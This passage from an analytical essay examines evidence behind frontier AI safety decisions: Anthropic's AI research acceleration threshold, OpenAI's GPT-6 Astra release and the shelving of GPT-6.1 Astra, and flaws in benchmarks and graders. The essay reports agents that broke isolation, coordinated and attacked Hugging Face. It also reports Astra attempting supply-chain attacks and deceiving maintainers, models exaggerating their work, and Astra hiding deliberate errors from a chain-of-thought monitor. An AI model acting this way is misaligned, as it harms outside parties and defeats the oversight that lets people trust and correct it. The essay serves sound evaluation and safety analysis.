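A twelvefold gain would not quite double the pace of research if half of the time depends on staff, but a fourfold gain would be enough if 70% does. The survey answers are therefore consistent with a doubling, as METR later observed, but also with much smaller and much larger effects. The answers may also be too high. METR suspects that staff overestimated the fourfold gain, and the twelvefold figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, which may attract the most enthusiastic users. The increase from one survey to the next is better evidence that the newer models are more useful, although it still depends on people judging their own work consistently.

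Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" includes work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

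The trend is striking, but two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, particularly when the earlier one is known only to be below 1%. The index also measures who directs the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude led many projects that nobody would otherwise have done, the index would rise even if those projects contributed little to the next model. Claude could also make every researcher twice as fast while leading few projects, and the index would stay low.

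### How Anthropic reached "not crossed"

Anthropic has avoided most of these difficulties for some models by comparing them with an earlier one. In May, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. Mythos 5.1 did advance it slightly, so the September card had to address both parts of the threshold.

To judge whether Mythos 5.1 could substitute for researchers and engineers, the company relied mainly on the experience of staff who had used it extensively in their daily work. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored key instructions. It also repeated actions that were not working and sometimes destroyed its own work.

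Anthropic also has a private test called CoBench, in which a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace research staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, perhaps because it ran shorter investigations. The test is useful for ruling out that a model could replace research staff because the tasks are real and unpublished. A score above 85% would be much weaker evidence that a model could replace them, since finding the cause of a known fault is only one part of research and does not include choosing what to study.

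The company no longer ran its older automated tests of research ability. Recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of them, so, as with biology, the company would have learned little from further passes.

METR, an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1 over ten working days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a researcher, and added three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier models at training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. It remained below expert level on an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual arguments, both of which need more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but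 would noticeably speed up researchers.

The card's executive summary describes METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's assessment that the risk from automated research is low. METR's results support the finding on substitution but provide almost no evidence about acceleration, because METR did not estimate how much the model sped up Anthropic's research and explained that it was not checking compliance with any threshold.

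Anthropic assessed acceleration using its own index of model capability and internal measures that it mostly kept private. The index, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI), is its version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, compared with 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. Each score has a 95% interval about ten points wide, so the differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

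All three were above the trend line for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had caused a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year, but one year they also jump 10 points at once. They would gain 20 points that year, which looks like a doubling, and 10 the next. With only a year of data, it is hard to tell such a jump from a lasting acceleration, which is what the threshold concerns.

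Anthropic also acknowledged that its indicators lag. If its pace had doubled at the start of June, a twelve-month average ending on 1 September would have risen by only 25%. This lag is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, because the measure is least informative about the most recent and most capable models.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. It considered the staff survey weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on non-public material, including the survey questions and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

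Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true of the central estimate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold.

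### What METR found inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the question. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing power and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

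According to thezvi, the public models' scores could still be explained by a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. But when METR added newer, unreleased internal models, the scores kept climbing faster than before. METR estimated that they had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
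| AECI with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| One private indicator from August | 1.97 times |
| An Anthropic system card for a Haiku model, according to thezvi | About 1.7 times |

The agreement among these six measurements is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Most draw on the same models and benchmarks, nearly all the data came from Anthropic, and METR's overall judgement took the AECI result into account.

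The main estimate is nevertheless strong evidence that progress has sped up. If we treat its interval as ordinary measurement error on a logarithmic scale, a result of 1.9 is about 16 times as likely if the true speed-up is 2 as if it is 1.3, but only about 1.2 times as likely as if it is 1.7. The estimate is therefore good evidence of a large acceleration rather than a slight one, but little evidence of which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

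METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain and said other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident of this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

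The public cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's report of about 100 pages, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the report had been redacted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that a public account of what was driving the speed-up would give others a roadmap. This is a reasonable ground for keeping details from competitors, but it does not explain why a second group of reviewers could not see them in confidence.

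### The case against a doubling

The figure of 1.4 is the most important piece of contrary evidence. METR offered two explanations for the gap between it and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores a misleading comparison. The first explanation would count against a doubling, while the second would cast less doubt on the 1.9. The published data do not show which is right.

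The choice of starting point also matters under Anthropic's policy. The version in force since July compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), whereas METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate during some earlier period, the speed-up under the policy would be smaller than METR's figure.

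Another objection is that METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. METR's own tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that this difference is real, because the model was strongest where it got frequent, clear feedback and weakest where it needed judgement. AI may be improving AI fastest at the things benchmarks can score. METR also considered the opposite possibility, that the index sometimes understates growth in real-world effects.

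The answer also depends on how much of the acceleration must come from AI. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by about 1.7 times. For AI alone to double the pace at that same share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times. The September card's phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" could support this stricter reading. According to Cotra, the policy itself requires only that overall progress has doubled and that automation is a plausible explanation. The 80% estimate more than meets the second condition.

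Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She has the better reading of the policy, because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Anthropic has good reason to expect one, since its central estimate is just below two, its newest models are pushing the figure up, and its indicators lag. The company seems close to accepting this. In the filing for its stock market launch in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on where the company stands.

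### Who has to prove what

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a biological threshold. For automated research, the company instead required evidence that the threshold had been crossed, and treated it as uncrossed because it did not observe a sustained doubling in the pace of research. If Anthropic had applied its 2025 standard in August, its private statement that a factor of two was plausible would have been enough to treat the research threshold as crossed.

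METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separates the question of pace from the question of danger. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

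If measurement error is the only source of uncertainty, METR's main estimate implies a probability of nearly 40% that the true speed-up is above two. Under the release rule given earlier, Anthropic should treat the threshold as crossed if a missed warning is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Doubts about the baseline and about AI's share could reduce the probability considerably. Even at 10%, Anthropic should treat the threshold as crossed if a missed warning is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

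That seems a fair description of the stakes when the response is tighter security, closer monitoring of the models' internal work and a confidential review by a second outside group. Those measures are a small burden compared with being unprepared for a further acceleration, and Anthropic can relax them if next year's data show that the jump was temporary. A halt to research would be a much larger burden, and an estimate that barely distinguishes 1.7 from 2 is not enough to justify one. METR's finding that the July models posed little catastrophic risk also counts against withdrawing them, though it is less reassuring about the models Anthropic has trained since.

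## The release of GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic was still deciding at the time whether it had crossed its own threshold for automated research. OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Before the end of the month, it had reportedly shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October.

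The two decisions depended on different evidence. Capability tests measure what a model can do, safeguard tests measure whether the public can get it to do harm, and alignment tests measure whether it does things nobody asked for. GPT-6 Astra's capability results were alarming, but OpenAI judged its safeguards and alignment good enough for release. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its alignment.

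### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

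OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, gives two reasons for strengthening safeguards: the evidence about Astra, and a July attack by OpenAI agents under test on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the attack, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and it kept one large training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). That post declared that the Critical level had been reached and said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) describes the restricted launch as a change of strategy, made especially in response to the July attack.

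### How strong the capability evidence was

The public benchmarks were the least reliable part of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that leaked answers may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

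OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, supervising it without offering any ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the kernel within 12 hours. Its attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that their test copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

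Irregular, an outside firm, got a more mixed result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, with large gains on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any of the seven in the "Elite" class. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but its published account describes success against only two, so the rating required some extrapolation on the side of caution. Irregular's failures do not refute the rating, because a capability score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI had let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 subagents.

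A finding of high capability is also more secure than a finding of low capability, because a model cannot fake a working attack by trying less hard. OpenAI's conclusions that Astra was below the Critical level for biology and the High level for AI self-improvement are therefore less secure. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to answer questions on a test of hazardous knowledge wrongly and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it deliberately underperformed in the real tests, but OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour.

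### Why a dangerous ability did not rule out release

The capability tests measured what Astra could do with the restrictions relaxed. The version most customers would get was much less useful to an attacker. When OpenAI asked this standard version to build working demonstrations of software flaws, it completed 2.4% of the requests, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders. For broader simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%, respectively. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers.

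Those percentages are for direct requests. A determined attacker will try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so the case for release depended on a series of claims about how well Astra and its safeguards would withstand attacks.

OpenAI's first claim was that the model itself had become harder to trick. It refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking earlier GPT models. Even a 91.5% refusal rate would not be enough alone, because if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

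Other safeguards had to catch what the model let through. OpenAI runs classifiers on conversations, and on some of Astra's internal activity, to block dangerous answers. If they stop 99% of the attacks that get past the model, each attempt has a 0.085% chance of success, and an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. If OpenAI bans the attacker after 20 attempts, that chance falls to 1.7%. Account bans are therefore an important part of the argument, but their value depends on how well OpenAI can recognise the same person under a new name. The calculation also assumes that the classifiers are not especially likely to miss the attacks that the model misses.

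Red-teaming tested these layers together. Four private organisations could see which layer had blocked each attempt, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing attacks, and the company says it put mitigations in place. One part of those searches used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The card does not report how often the four organisations had broken earlier models known to be vulnerable, so the strength of their null result is hard to judge.

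Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity, including long-running tasks. OpenAI argues that defenders need Astra to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The Daybreak results support that argument, since vetted users could get Astra to complete every task in the tests of finding, analysing and patching flaws.

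OpenAI had some evidence that few people could reach Astra's most dangerous abilities, and on that evidence the Critical rating was compatible with a restricted release. But restricting who can use a model does not stop it from attacking someone while working for an honest customer.

### What the attack on Hugging Face added

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, its agents in a cybersecurity evaluation probably attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July. METR investigated at the end of the summer and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation's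 scoring worked.

OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability. It learned instead that agents with separate tasks might find one another, cooperate and attack a company outside the test. No planned test had looked for this behavior. Like a successful red-team attack, the incident does not show how often the behavior occurs. OpenAI stresses that Astra was not involved and believes that the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident is stronger evidence about danger in internal testing than about danger to customers.

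It also cast doubt on the test environments. A test is unsafe to run if agents can leave it, and its scores may be misleading if they can talk to each other. By the approximation given earlier for related prompts, if 1,200 runs formed a single group with a correlation of 0.01 between their results, they would provide about as much information as 92 independent runs. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, so monitoring records from that period that show no problems are weak evidence of good behaviour.

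Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also reached outside targets. The institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, and some of the agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the model's cybersecurity classifiers. OpenAI adds that the instructions did not specify how agents could use the internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that set-up. He has a point about the institute's precautions, but customers also give agents internet access and vague instructions, so the behaviour is still relevant to a release decision.

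### Tests of what Astra does unasked

After July, OpenAI built a test modelled on the attack. The test used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, with a tempting target, called a honeypot, planted in the surrounding systems. A well-behaved model should leave the honeypot alone even if it cannot solve its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

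Most other tests also favoured Astra. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, had three days to look for deception and sabotage. UK AISI built a new simulation of difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so nothing real was at risk. The table's figures for this simulation come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). UK AISI obtained them with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off.

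| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to work around a warning or denied access | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in office tasks, under the default policy on asking for confirmation | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
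| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unrequested attack on outside software | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did worse only in the last row, which concerns the ability that had earned it its Critical rating. In some of these runs, Astra tried to get malicious code into open-source software outside the exercise and deceived the software's maintainers. The system card, published earlier in the month, gives a lower rate for this behaviour, 60 of 499 runs (12%), when the instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Clear instructions therefore greatly reduce this behaviour, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.4%.

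The reversal may be partly because the simulation counted completed attacks. A more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% reflects skill as well as willingness. Astra may also have realised that the targets were not real, a possibility it often considered in its reasoning. UK AISI says the results would be notably weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that the targets were simulated. But it adds that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them.

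Whatever the reason, the result reduces the value of the honeypot test. The simulation accidentally provided something close to the positive control discussed earlier, because a model known to go out of bounds in one setting had passed OpenAI's test without a single attack. Passing the honeypot test is therefore good evidence that a model will leave that kind of target alone, but weak evidence that it will respect limits in general. OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to say more clearly that the absence of failures in these tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. Apollo Research likewise did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence either way, because its testing was short and Astra often said it was being evaluated.

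### Fewer warnings from a model that reveals less

OpenAI's most realistic test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies and 34 of Astra's. If we treat the two counts as independent, the fall is between 30% and 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

A difference in detection rates is harder to rule out. OpenAI identified these cases by judging each model's chain of thought, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious violations, the two models' true violation rates would be equal if it caught 37% of Astra's. The actual drop in detection may not have been that large, but OpenAI could estimate it directly by planting known violations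 in both sets of replies.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told models to, for example, avoid certain words in their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of moderate-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot. When OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught all the attacks.

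OpenAI's monitoring system for customers does have access to the agent's actions, which makes this weakness less serious. However, it runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and for some API requests it can raise an alert but cannot stop the task. OpenAI treats monitoring as a second layer and alignment as the main protection. The argument for letting Astra act for customers therefore rested mostly on the alignment tests, whose results conflicted.

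### What critics and defenders said about Astra

Critics focused on this part of the case. Transformer described Astra as a model with dangerous cybersecurity abilities that researchers cannot understand or confidently control. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objected that the launch announcement contrasted Astra's clean record with GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour but left out the UK AISI findings. The full card included them, but a customer who read only the announcement would have got a much more favourable impression. A commentary on the card, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, welcomed the broad monitoring and the better resistance to jailbreaks, but rejected general claims about alignment based on counts of flags in everyday tasks.

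Outside testers also had little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, which tested Astra's biological abilities, got four business days, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary.

The best defence of the release is that customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped far more often in most tests, so replacing it with Astra would probably reduce everyday problems such as unauthorised purchases. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, also offered some reassurance about motives, telling NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack fits this view. Neither argument is conclusive for cybersecurity,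 where Astra can do much more damage when it oversteps, and where an agent pursuing only a better score can still attack a real company.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra was different

The public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is much thinner. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision implies that OpenAI did not think greater ability could make up for that failure. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so outsiders usually do not see failure rates for a shelved model. Without those rates, we cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra or whether OpenAI had raised its standard.

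OpenAI had fewer ways to work around this problem than it had with Astra's hacking ability. The hacking risk came mainly from what customers might ask for, so OpenAI could keep Astra's most dangerous features from most of them. A model that exceeds its instructions is a risk even with vetted customers, and a more capable model is likely to do more harm each time it does so.

Customers also had less to lose from waiting the second time. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units. Holding back Astra would have left customers with GPT-5.6 Sol, a loss of perhaps 5 units, while holding back GPT-6.1 Astra left them with Astra, a loss of 1. Under the release rule given earlier, OpenAI should have released Astra if the odds of danger were below 1 to 20, but GPT-6.1 Astra only if they were below 1 to 100. A 3% chance of danger would have justified releasing Astra but not GPT-6.1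 Astra. OpenAI could therefore have been consistent in releasing one and shelving the other even if both models had behaved equally well.

A critic could still object that Astra did not reliably stay within its scope either. It tried to get around warnings in 19% of OpenAI's own test runs, and OpenAI had the UK AISI findings before the launch. The evidence supported releasing Astra for ordinary work and limiting its hacking features to vetted defenders. But the objection is persuasive for long unsupervised tasks with open internet access, which the evidence did not yet support because UK AISI was still investigating whether Astra attacked only when it believed its surroundings were simulated. OpenAI could have withheld those tasks until the institute had an answer, with little effect on most customers. Based on what has been reported, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the right decision.

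OpenAI instead gave Astra more independence. On 29 September, the day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", which are always-on agents powered by Astra. The rate of serious flags in the replayed coding tasks was about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, an agent that completed 1,000 such tasks would have a 47% chance of at least one serious flag. Dots may do safer work than OpenAI's engineers, and better monitoring may stop some violations, but an always-on agent can complete enough tasks for even a low failure rate to matter.

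## Why the sources disagreed

GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test, but it completed unrequested attacks in 29% of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated runs. All six decisions involved a conflict like this, and in each one the missing evidence was directly relevant to the disputed point.

| Decision | Evidence present | Evidence missing | What disagreed | What decided it | Learned afterwards |
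|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the GPT-4o update | Offline tests, A/B test, staff trials | Any test for sycophancy | Good scores and user approval; testers' unease | User approval | Users noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Approval of Waymo's taxis | Hazard analysis, simulation, supervised driving, then the crash record | Enough miles to compare deaths; a rate of school-bus violations | Few crashes; repeated illegal passing of school buses | Twelve criteria and a board's judgement | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers; violations after the software fix |
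| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent | Question sets, red-teaming, one small planning trial | A trial of laboratory work | High test scores; critical errors in plans | Neither company could rule out danger | A trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit but could not exclude a doubling |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons | Expert ratings, tabletop exercise, unpublished tests | Specialists and generalists working without the model | High automated scores; middling expert ratings | Weaknesses that experts reported | No outcome to observe |
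| Anthropic's threshold for AI research | Benchmarks, staff reports, capability index | An up-to-date measure of overall progress | Large gains reported by staff; model scores on trend | No sustained doubling observed | METR estimated a speed-up of about two |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Capability, safeguard and alignment tests | A test of whether Astra attacks targets it believes are real | A clean test by OpenAI; attacks in the UK simulation | Restricted access for Astra; GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its scope | The UK institute's question about Astra's beliefs remained open |

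### A model's knowledge and a person's success

Claude Opus 4 scored above the experts' average on virology questions, but in a laboratory trial, novices with models of its generation finished the core tasks no more often than novices without them. The results differ because the questions test a model's knowledge, while the trial tested what people could do with a model's help. Researchers can measure the difference by comparing people alone, the model alone and people using the model, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

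*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made this comparison with 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that OpenAI, Google and Meta all report for their models. In the main study, 650 online workers chatted with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and earned a bonus for each correct answer. When the models had to answer with a single letter, as in many benchmark runs, their scores differed from the accuracy of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. The average difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer freely, as a chatbot does. About half of the gap therefore came from the format of the test, and a developer could remove that part by letting the model answer freely, without recruiting human participants.

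Users accounted for much of the remaining disagreement. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. People's questions were less precise than the benchmark's, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. People also sometimes caught mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. The study shows that a large lead on a benchmark can mostly disappear in use, but its numbers do not carry over to virology because it covered mathematics, physics and moral questions with models that are now old.

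### Coding tests that were wrong in both directions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes the opposite fault, tests that pass solutions maintainers would reject. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written solutions, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure to correct for the reviewers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its solutions approved would get a corrected score of 50%.

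After this correction, the approval rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the original problem. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found similar weaknesses on 18 tasks. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review.

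METR also looked for good solutions that the tests had wrongly rejected, and found one among 27 problems. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit because the two groups checked different things. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed and asked whether the tests would reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether maintainers would accept the code a model had actually written. If a faulty test rejected code that was also bad, METR would not count it as a wrong rejection. Auditors should therefore examine passes as well as failures, and include solutions known to be good to measure their own error rate.

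AI graders need the same kind of audit. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests literary and linguistic analysis. Human graders scored two models 37.8 points above their base versions, which lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the grading, the gap was 26.6 points. The change of grader may not explain the whole difference, because missing answers counted as zero in the human assessment, while the base models answered every question in another run. The human graders and Sol both ranked the base models last. An AI grader can therefore be good enough to rank models but unreliable for deciding whether a score has crossed a fixed threshold.

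Length is one likely source of error. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with people. On one benchmark, text length was the factor most strongly associated with disagreement for every judge. Anthropic blamed shorter answers for a fall in one of its virology scores. It could test that explanation by having experts regrade a sample of long and short answers.

### Too little time or too few tools

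GPT-6 Astra broke into hardened software in tests by OpenAI's experts but not in tests by the outside firm Irregular, perhaps partly because of the time and subagents OpenAI allowed it. Testers can check such an explanation by repeating a test with more time and computing power until the score stops rising. If success rises from 20% to 35% to 50% as the budget doubles twice, they can't treat 50% as the model's limit.

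Resources can also change which model looks stronger. Anthropic ran its virus-shell test under five conditions that varied whether the model had a ready-made protein model or a collection of sequences for training its own. Claude Mythos 5.1 beat every other model when it had only its own reasoning, but did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 when it could train a protein model on sequences from a related virus. Each model had only eight attempts per condition, but a developer that uses an older model as its safety baseline should still compare it with the new model under more than one condition.

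In red-teaming, the instructions matter too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, using the same attacking model and method and changing only the instructions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples produced more successful attacks, and those that defined the harm produced fewer. These last two findings are less certain because all the instructions came from five original templates, which differed in other ways. The attackers were programs, and people may respond differently to the same instructions. Still, when two red teams disagree about a model, they should swap instructions before anyone concludes that one team is more skilled.

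### Small studies and strict tests

The three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 disagreed sharply about how much it helped. An outside review by MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons, which relied mostly on human evaluations, may have involved fewer than ten experts.

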